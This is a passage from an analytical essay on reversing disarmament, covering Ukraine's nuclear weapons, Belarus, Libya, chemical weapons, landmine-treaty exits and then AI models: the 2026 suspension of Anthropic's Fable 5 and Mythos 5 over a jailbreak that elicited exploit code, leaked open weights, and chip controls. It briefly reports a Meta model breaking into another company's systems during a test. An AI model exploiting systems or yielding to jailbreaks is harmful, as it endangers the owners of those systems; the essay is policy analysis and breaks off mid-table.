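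Many Ukrainian leaders now regret the decision. Rose Gottemoeller, another of the American negotiators, writes that in 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky attacked the memorandum days before the full-scale invasion, and that his foreign minister called giving up the weapons a mistake (Gottemoeller, in *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*). Kostenko, who in the 1990s had wanted to keep some of the missiles, said in June 2026 that the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept its weapons (LB.ua, *Юрій Костенко*, 2026).

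But Ukraine has not acted on this regret, and its disarmament has lasted thirty years even though Russia broke the promise it made in return. In October 2024 Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then explained that it was choosing NATO. Ukraine remains in the NPT, and the IAEA still inspects its nuclear material.

The difficulty of rebuilding helps explain this. In 1993 Ukrainian scientists estimated that the country could make centrifuges and enrich uranium within five to seven years, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Ukraine would now have to do this under Russian bombardment, while depending on Western governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

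The breach may do more damage to future disarmament, because the next country will ask for more than Ukraine got. Ukraine is already doing so. In the current peace talks, the American envoy Jared Kushner has spoken of guarantees like NATO's Article 5, which commits members to help an ally under attack but lets each decide how. Kuchma told Averre that any new arrangement must set out exactly who does what, and in which circumstances.

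### Whether nuclear weapons would have protected Ukraine

The political scientist John Mearsheimer warned in 1993 that Ukraine should not disarm. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued in four steps:

1. Russia and Ukraine were likely to come into conflict, because they shared a long, unprotected border and a history of enmity, and disagreed over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.
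2. Ukraine could not defend itself with conventional forces against a country about three times as powerful.
3. No Western state would give it a meaningful security guarantee.
4. Only nuclear weapons could therefore deter a Russian attack.

Mearsheimer also considered whether Russia could destroy the weapons in a surprise attack. In the worst case, Ukraine would lose all its bombers and 90% of its 176 long-range missiles. That would leave 13 SS-19s with six warheads each and five SS-24s with ten:

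13 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 128 warheads

Even a tenth of these would devastate Russia if they reached its cities. But the calculation assumes that Ukraine could fire the surviving missiles, and in 1993 it could not do so without Moscow. Mearsheimer noted this but reported that Ukraine was developing its own command system. The figures therefore describe a deterrent that Ukraine might have had later.

Mearsheimer's article was right about the danger from Russia and about Western reluctance to promise military help. But it also called a nuclear Ukraine inevitable, and within months Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons. Mearsheimer expected a Russian attack to defeat Ukraine's army eventually, but Ukraine has used a great deal of Western equipment to resist a full-scale invasion for almost five years. Both mistakes came partly from underestimating what Western governments could offer short of a guarantee.

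Steven Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, wrote the opposing article in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He grants that Mearsheimer's claims about peace and security are serious and look convincing at first, but rejects the conclusion.

One major objection is that Ukraine might have faced a war before it could use the weapons. Gottemoeller thinks that cutting Moscow's command lines would have led to an early conflict, possibly a nuclear one. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2023) argues that the arsenal would probably have made Ukraine more of a target and taken money from its other defences. Mearsheimer accepted that Russia would consider a preventive war, but thought the risk of even a few warheads going off would deter it.

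Nobody can test these claims, but the critics' case seems stronger for the first few years. Keeping the weapons would have given Russia a reason to attack before Ukraine had a reliable deterrent, and Ukraine would have had few allies. The case for a deterrent is better for 2014 or 2022, if Ukraine had somehow survived until then with a working arsenal.

Budjeryn doubts this comparison is useful, because a Ukraine that had kept the weapons "would not be the same country it is today". Pifer says it would probably have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO, large aid programmes, and Western support for low-interest loans. Both were writing in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Budjeryn's later book. Gottemoeller adds that disarming gave Ukraine three decades to develop the national identity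 that has helped it fight.

Budjeryn also stresses that Ukraine could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so it could not have replaced its ageing warheads. The article in War on the Rocks emphasises the capabilities Ukraine did have, including possible access to a Soviet warhead design, and concludes that it lacked the political motive for a deterrent rather than the expertise. The two accounts are compatible. A government with enough determination and money might have filled the gaps within a decade, but Ukraine's government had neither.

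In the same forum, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets draws a different lesson from the war. Russia's nuclear weapons kept American troops out of Ukraine because Washington feared escalation. Other governments can see that nuclear weapons protected the attacker, whatever they believe about the ones Ukraine gave up.

### Belarus as a host

Belarus may again have nuclear weapons on its soil, although they would belong to Russia. In February 2022 it removed the aim of being nuclear-free from its constitution, and in 2023 Putin announced plans to station short-range nuclear weapons there. Putin has since said they have arrived, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

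There is good evidence that Belarus is preparing to host Russian nuclear warheads, but much less that any are there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes an exercise in May 2026 in which troops practised delivering mock warheads to units in the field. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who track the world's nuclear forces, think a storage site in Belarus is nearly complete. However, a NATO official said in June 2026 that the alliance saw the infrastructure but no warheads, according to Channel 24's *У НАТО відповіли, чи є російська ядерна зброя на території Білорусі* (2026).

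Some earlier reports of warheads in Belarus may have confused them with the weapons that carry them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* notes that Western officials had confirmed a deployment without making clear whether they meant the warheads or the weapons. Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus* reports that Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, thinks the warheads are probably still in Russia, where the nearest central store is in the Bryansk region, which borders Belarus.

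Russia has also sent units equipped with Oreshnik missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, to Belarus. Researchers used satellite images to identify a likely base at a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border (Lewis, 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). By September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief was saying that parts of the missile brigade had arrived (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat to Kyiv*).

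If Russia keeps control of any warheads in Belarus, Belarus is only a host, like the NATO countries that store American bombs, and the number of nuclear-armed states stays the same. But the withdrawal of Soviet missiles in the 1990s depended on Russia wanting them back. Lukashenko had been willing to keep them, so once Russia's policy changed, little in Belarus prevented nuclear weapons from returning. These weapons could leave again just as easily. In November 2026 Lukashenko said he would compromise on removing the missiles if the West did not move weapons closer to Russia, according to Kommersant's *Лукашенко допустил вывоз из Белоруссии ракет, способных нести ядерное оружие* (2026).

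### The lesson of Gaddafi's fall

In March 2011 a coalition including the United States, Britain and France began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Saif al-Islam Gaddafi told Russian television that the lesson for any country was to be strong and never trust NATO. Ludovica Castelli, a historian of nuclear policy, collects this and similar reactions in an article for the Stimson Center, a US think tank.

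Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, mocked Libya's Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West after "empty threats". He compared what Libya got in return to sweets for a child, and said Iran had increased its own nuclear efforts. North Korea called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency said Iraq's Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes.

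Castelli argues that such experiences have made other states much less likely to consider disarming. The statements are weak evidence of this, because both governments already had reasons to continue. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Gaddafi fell, so his fall was not its reason for building them. Libya gave it a good argument for keeping them, but a government that never intended to disarm would have used the same argument.

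Libya's example did not stop Iran from bargaining over its nuclear programme. In 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Libya's example may have influenced the terms, since Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges running, while Libya had shipped all of its own away. The United States left the agreement in 2018, which gave Iran a more direct reason to distrust American promises.

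The Libyan example made talks with North Korea harder in 2018 but did not stop them. John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed following the "Libya model", and North Korea threatened to withdraw from a planned summit between Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump. Trump cancelled the meeting after further angry statements, but it took place on the original date in June. Showing that Libya changed a decision to disarm would require records of a government that was ready to give up its weapons but drew back because of what had happened to Gaddafi, and no such records are public.

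It is also doubtful that the nuclear programme could have saved Gaddafi. It was failing when he gave it up, and might well not have produced a weapon by 2011. He still had chemical weapons that year, and they did not deter the intervention. But even governments that doubt he would have had a bomb can conclude that disarming earned him little protection. Castelli writes that Libyan officials were already disappointed by late 2004, because the United States was slow to lift sanctions and the security assurances they expected had not come.

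### Chemical weapons: declared stocks and Syria's hidden ones

Chemical weapons provide a much larger test than nuclear ones. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes to the OPCW. Inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by the time the United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023. This was 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force and 11 years after its final deadline for destruction.

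Syria was one of the eight. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The country was in the middle of a civil war, but ships had taken the last of these chemicals out by June 2014.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW inspectors kept finding discrepancies, and Syria repeatedly amended its account. By late 2024 the OPCW had listed 26 problems, of which 19 remained unresolved. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

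If Syria had kept some of the precursor all along, its disarmament was never complete, and the later attack was not a case of a reversal failing to last. It would then illustrate the first premise, that nobody can find everything, rather than the fourth. This matters for policy because better promises to the Syrian government would not have revealed the missing chemicals. Better inspections might have, although they would still have depended on access that the government controlled.

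Inspectors' access in Syria improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams have visited suspected sites, taken samples and collected documents. The organisation believes that more than 100 places besides the 26 declared sites may have been involved in the programme. That number shows how much inspectors did not know, but the sites do not necessarily all still hold weapons. As in Libya in 2011, inspectors learned things after a change of government that years of questions had not revealed.

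Russia is another reason to be careful with the word "declared". It finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

Even so, the treaty removed tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons that armies could have used in a major war. A small hidden stock can still kill many people, but it cannot support chemical warfare on that scale.

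### Leaving the landmine treaty

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states border Russia, and all five had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the five governments decided they might need such mines to slow an attack. A state can leave the treaty by giving six months' notice.

| Country | Joined the treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
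|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

Some of the states leaving the Mine Ban Treaty also plan to produce mines. Officials in Lithuania and Finland said in 2025 that their countries planned to start production in 2026, for their own forces and for Ukraine. In December 2025 Poland announced that it would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, to help fortify its eastern border. Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, because the treaty delays the exit of any state in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

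These exits are the clearest support for the fourth premise. Five democracies gave up a weapon, destroyed their stocks, and reclaimed the right to have it when the threat returned. Russia, the neighbour they feared, had never joined the treaty, so they had disarmed without it doing the same.

Ukraine has faced a greater threat than the five states that left the landmine treaty, but it has not returned to nuclear weapons, probably because doing so would be harder and riskier. A factory can make simple mines within months, and allies did little to punish the five for leaving. A state that left the NPT would need years to build a bomb, would face sanctions, and might provoke an attack before it finished. Not every neighbour of Russia responded to the threat by leaving the landmine treaty, since Norway has stayed in.

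### Reversals that have held

In the cases below, no country that gave up nuclear weapons or a weapons programme has since built a weapon of its own.

| Country | What it gave up | Nuclear-free since | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Its own weapons | 1991 | 35 |
| Argentina | An early-stage programme | 1991 | 35 |
| Brazil | An early-stage programme | 1991 | 35 |
| Kazakhstan | Inherited weapons | 1995 | 31 |
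| Ukraine | Inherited weapons | 1996 | 30 |
| Belarus | Inherited weapons | 1996, apart from any Russian warheads now there | 30 |
| Libya | An unfinished programme | 2004 | 22 |

For Argentina and Brazil, 1991 is the year they agreed to inspect each other. The seven countries have gone a total of 218 years without building a weapon, which sounds reassuring but leaves a good deal of uncertainty. A common statistical rule says that if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Here that gives

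3 / 218 ≈ 1.4% per country per year

At that rate, the chance that a given country would return within thirty years is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^30 ≈ 34%

The true figure may be much lower. The rule also assumes that a return is equally likely every year, although it is far more likely in a crisis.

Kazakhstan's reversal has grown firmer with time. In 2006 it signed a treaty making Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The Ulba plant, which once held the uranium the United States bought, now houses an IAEA reserve of reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. Russia made the same promises to Kazakhstan as to Ukraine but has not invaded it, so nobody knows how Kazakhstan would respond if Russia broke them.

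South Africa also has little reason to return to nuclear weapons. It has no nuclear-armed neighbour, and its governments since 1994 have gained standing abroad from disarming. It still has the uranium, so the reversal has lasted more because of policy than because of a lack of means.

Argentina and Brazil are the best example of rivals reversing course together. Under military rule, each developed enrichment technology outside international inspection, partly out of worry about the other. After civilian governments took over, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Since 1991 a joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's sites, and the IAEA also inspects them. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

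Neither Brazil nor Argentina gave up nuclear technology. Brazil still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it could probably build a bomb much sooner than Libya could. But neither country has an armed rival next door, and each can monitor the other's nuclear activities. The states leaving the landmine treaty had no such arrangement with Russia.

### Who gives weapons up

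This record may exaggerate how easily other states could disarm, because the states that gave up weapons may be those that valued them least. Suppose ten states value their weapons at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each disarms if it is offered at least that much. An offer of 4 persuades four states, which value their weapons at 2.5 on average, compared with 7.5 for the six that keep them. An observer who studied only the four that disarmed would conclude that an offer of 4 is enough, but each of the other six would need at least 5.

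The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. Laboratories gave up smallpox virus when they had little use for it, South Africa's bombs had modest military value, and Libya's nuclear programme was not working. In the forum on Budjeryn's book, the historian Robin Möser highlights Budjeryn's finding that the three Soviet successor states' willingness to disarm depended heavily on how well they got on with Russia. Belarus had the best relations with Russia and asked for the least, while Ukraine bargained hardest because it felt most threatened. Ukraine did disarm in the end, so not all the cases were easy ones. But Pifer thinks that if Kyiv had seriously believed Russia might invade, the outcome could have been quite different.

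Selection also affects how long reversals seem to last, since a state that never much wanted a weapon has little reason to go back to it. The landmine treaty is a rough test of this, because the five states that left had been reluctant to join, which was a fair sign that they might leave. None of them was a member when the treaty came into force in 1999, and the two with the most mines to destroy, Finland and Poland, joined last.

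The states that started a nuclear weapons programme but never built a bomb are also a selected group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) attributes their not building one to alliances with nuclear-armed states, American pressure, poor management of the programmes, and norms against the weapons. Several of these causes would do little to disarm the nine states that have the bomb today. Those states have already solved the management problems, and most do not rely on another country's weapons for protection.

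However, the value a state places on its weapons can change. South Africa's government valued its bombs less once the war in Angola was over and apartheid was ending, and Argentina and Brazil lost much of their interest in the bomb as their rivalry faded. Reducing the threat a reluctant state faces can therefore persuade it to give up its weapons, just like a larger offer. But the threat can return, as it did for Finland and Poland.

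## AI models: hosted access that was withdrawn and weights that stay in circulation

Poland has to manufacture mines before it can lay them again, but a withdrawn AI model works again as soon as somebody loads a surviving copy of its weights. Whether a government can take a model out of use therefore depends mostly on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps them on its own or its partners' computers, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by letting other people download the weights. In June 2026 a US government order led to the shutdown of two hosted models within hours. Meta and Microsoft had much less success when they tried to withdraw weights that other people had already downloaded.

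### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, a leading US developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

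On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the controls as the most significant step the US government had taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

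| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
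| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 starts to return |

Lutnick cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

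The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises how David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the government's position. By Sacks's account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, usually publishes its models' weights. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code for the one exploit. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying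 the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw. But if its tests were right, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get from its rivals. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

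Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a new filter. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

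### Whether using a model is an export

The order depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. US export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules count this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who handles the weights probably receives the technology in this sense. But a customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

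The government could argue that access to a hosted model is a controlled release because customers can extract much of what the model knows by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the original code, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make hosted access a controlled release.

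Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. This theory would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

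In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked about the legal basis for the controls and whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted. A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. These legal doubts did not affect the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed long before any court could have ruled.

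### What the suspension achieved

The first two premises of the argument against reversal did not hold for these models, because Anthropic knew where the weights were and complied despite disagreeing. But the number of holders did not fall, since Anthropic kept the weights throughout. The number of users fell, but only for 19 days. Rebuilding time was about a day because Anthropic only had to reopen access once it had permission.

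A government can let a company offer a hosted model and still cut off access if the model turns out to be dangerous, which makes it much less risky to wait before concentrating control. Users bear most of the burden when access is cut off. CEPA, a US think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans.

When access to a model ends, people keep the programs it wrote, the software flaws it found and any answers they saved, including answers they might use to train another model. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so people probably kept little from it. If a government waited a year before ending access, they would keep far more.

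The suspension also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the day after the suspension and advertised access without borders, according to an article in Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the suspension did not cause the release, but it made that promise more attractive.

The US government kept using its influence over hosted models after June. In July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

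### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were also passing the files directly to one another over a file-sharing network. Within days a programmer wrote software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. That June two US senators questioned Meta about the leak. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. More than two years after the leak, copies of the original weights were still on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

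Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down about a day later. They said they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, which the company required before release. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back online. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the files, so Microsoft had little legal basis for stopping them. Other companies were still offering the model to customers a year later.

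Neither company tried as hard to recover its model as a frightened government might have. Microsoft withdrew its model over a missed test rather than a known danger, and Meta soon gave away a better model than the one it had lost control of. But a determined search would probably also have failed. The Swiss government could not find every copy of the Khan network's weapon designs in its own offices, and thousands of strangers had downloaded LLaMA.

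The people who downloaded these models had no reason to delete them, and they had nothing to rebuild because the files still worked. Hardly anyone needs the original LLaMA today, because better models are free. But each replacement is more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous.

### How far open models are behind

Controlling access to hosted models keeps a capability from spreading only until someone publishes an open model that has it. How long that takes depends on the gap between the best open and closed models. The latest measurement, published on 16 October 2026, puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. It is listed on *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

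| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months before it. But AISI found a somewhat larger gap in longer exercises, which are more like a real attack.

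The two estimates for general capability differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI combined many tests into one index, while CAISI compared a single Chinese model with the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests also affects the estimate. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests.

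How well Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, compares with other models depends on the task. It beat Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

These figures allow a rough forecast. If the gap of six to seven months holds, an open model should match the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 at about this date:

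9 June 2026 + 6 to 7 months = 9 December 2026 to 9 January 2027

It could take longer, since the gap seems larger for long tasks and a developer might decide not to publish such a model. But even a permanent government ban on Mythos 5 would probably have delayed the spread of its capabilities by months rather than years.

Such a delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations that look for flaws in their own software, and later open models cannot exploit the flaws they fix. They also have to get the fixes to users quickly. In October Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

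### What governments could still do

Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can make the model harder to use. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. Ordinary businesses would also stop using a banned model.

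The journalist Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while criminals abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. The comparison works best for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud. Banning a model from popular websites could prevent much of that harm, but it would do far less against a small, capable group that needs only one copy. Similarly, consolidating smallpox virus made accidents less likely but could not rule out a hidden military stock.

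A ban would be more effective against models too large to run at home, because users would have to buy or rent expensive computers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Restricting future releases would be more effective still, since a government could act while only the developer had the weights. The difficulty is that one release is enough to supply everyone. Suppose ten developers could each train a dangerous model, and each had only a 10% chance of publishing it despite the rules. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish is

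1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

So a country gains little by restraining its own developers if foreign ones keep publishing. MacCarthy acknowledges this problem and suggests that the United States and China cooperate on narrow technical risks. He would also require any model sold in the United States to pass a safety assessment, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

Governments can also punish people who use a model for hacking or other crimes. This leaves legitimate users alone and does not require anyone to find the copies. But it deters only people who think the authorities can identify and reach them, and it comes too late if a single misuse could be catastrophic.

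### The American and Chinese debates

In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against the idea. More than 150 companies signed Nvidia's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that US leadership in AI depends on building a strong open ecosystem, not on any single leading model.

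The campaign seems to have influenced the government's plans. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release, and the framework left out open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, added that open models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough in capability (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)). In October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it remained unclear which models it covers.

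This exemption is backwards if the aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes. The government can correct an error about a hosted model after release, as it did in June, but reviewing an open model is useful only before release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier version, which Meta kept closed, had broken into another company's systems during a test. The fact that anyone will be able to download the new version is a poor reason to review it less strictly.

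Users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and opponents of such reviews argue that this makes the reviews pointless. It is a good reason not to rely on safeguards, but reviewers could test what the model can do without them and decide whether it is safe to publish at all.

A stronger objection is that strict rules would favour a few large companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models would protect closed American ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. A licensing system could also face a First Amendment challenge, as the injunction against *The Progressive* did. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building in protections for speech anyway.

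China's choices may matter more, because its developers publish many of the most capable open models. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called in that speech for keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two goals.

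Open releases have served China well so far. They have spread Chinese technology abroad, attracted investment and talent to its start-ups, and undercut the prices of American companies. They also suit developers who lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. The government could stop these releases, so it presumably did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous.

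Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people. A model that threatened China's computer networks might change it. That would give Beijing and Washington a common interest in holding back some future releases, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

### Open weights and political freedom

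Alex Gladstein, who works at the Human Rights Foundation helping activists use AI, makes the political case for open models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy). An activist who plans a protest with a hosted model sends those plans to a company. A government may demand the records, or a spy or dishonest employee may steal them. If she runs an open model on her own computer, nobody else sees what she asks. Hosted services also usually require a bank card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments.

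The June suspension strengthens this argument. An official letter that gave no reason ended access for users everywhere, most of whom had no vote in the country that sent it. A more repressive government could use the same power against models that help its critics. It could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded, so the permanence that worries those who fear misuse also protects activists.

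For now, though, the protection is limited. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. The most capable open models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most activists would have to rent that hardware and trust a company again, although they could choose one outside their government's reach. Authoritarian governments can download the same models and have far more computers to run them on.

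Restricting only the most dangerous future releases would leave activists with the models they already have, but it might give governments a legal tool they could later use more widely. Safety and political freedom conflict least while the dangerous models are too large for individuals to run. The conflict will become harder to avoid as smaller models gain the same abilities.

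## AI hardware and physical inputs: what could still be brought under control

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them for good, but they need chips to run the model and far more chips to train a successor. Bomb makers similarly need uranium or plutonium, so governments guard those materials instead of chasing every copy of a bomb design. AI chips share some of the properties that make these materials easier to control than information. Only a few companies can make them, they are expensive, and they can't be copied like files. If governments could inspect most of the world's AI chips, they might be able to limit what people do with weights that can't be taken back.

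### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has published a detailed plan of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity if built with present methods. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

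The draft sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
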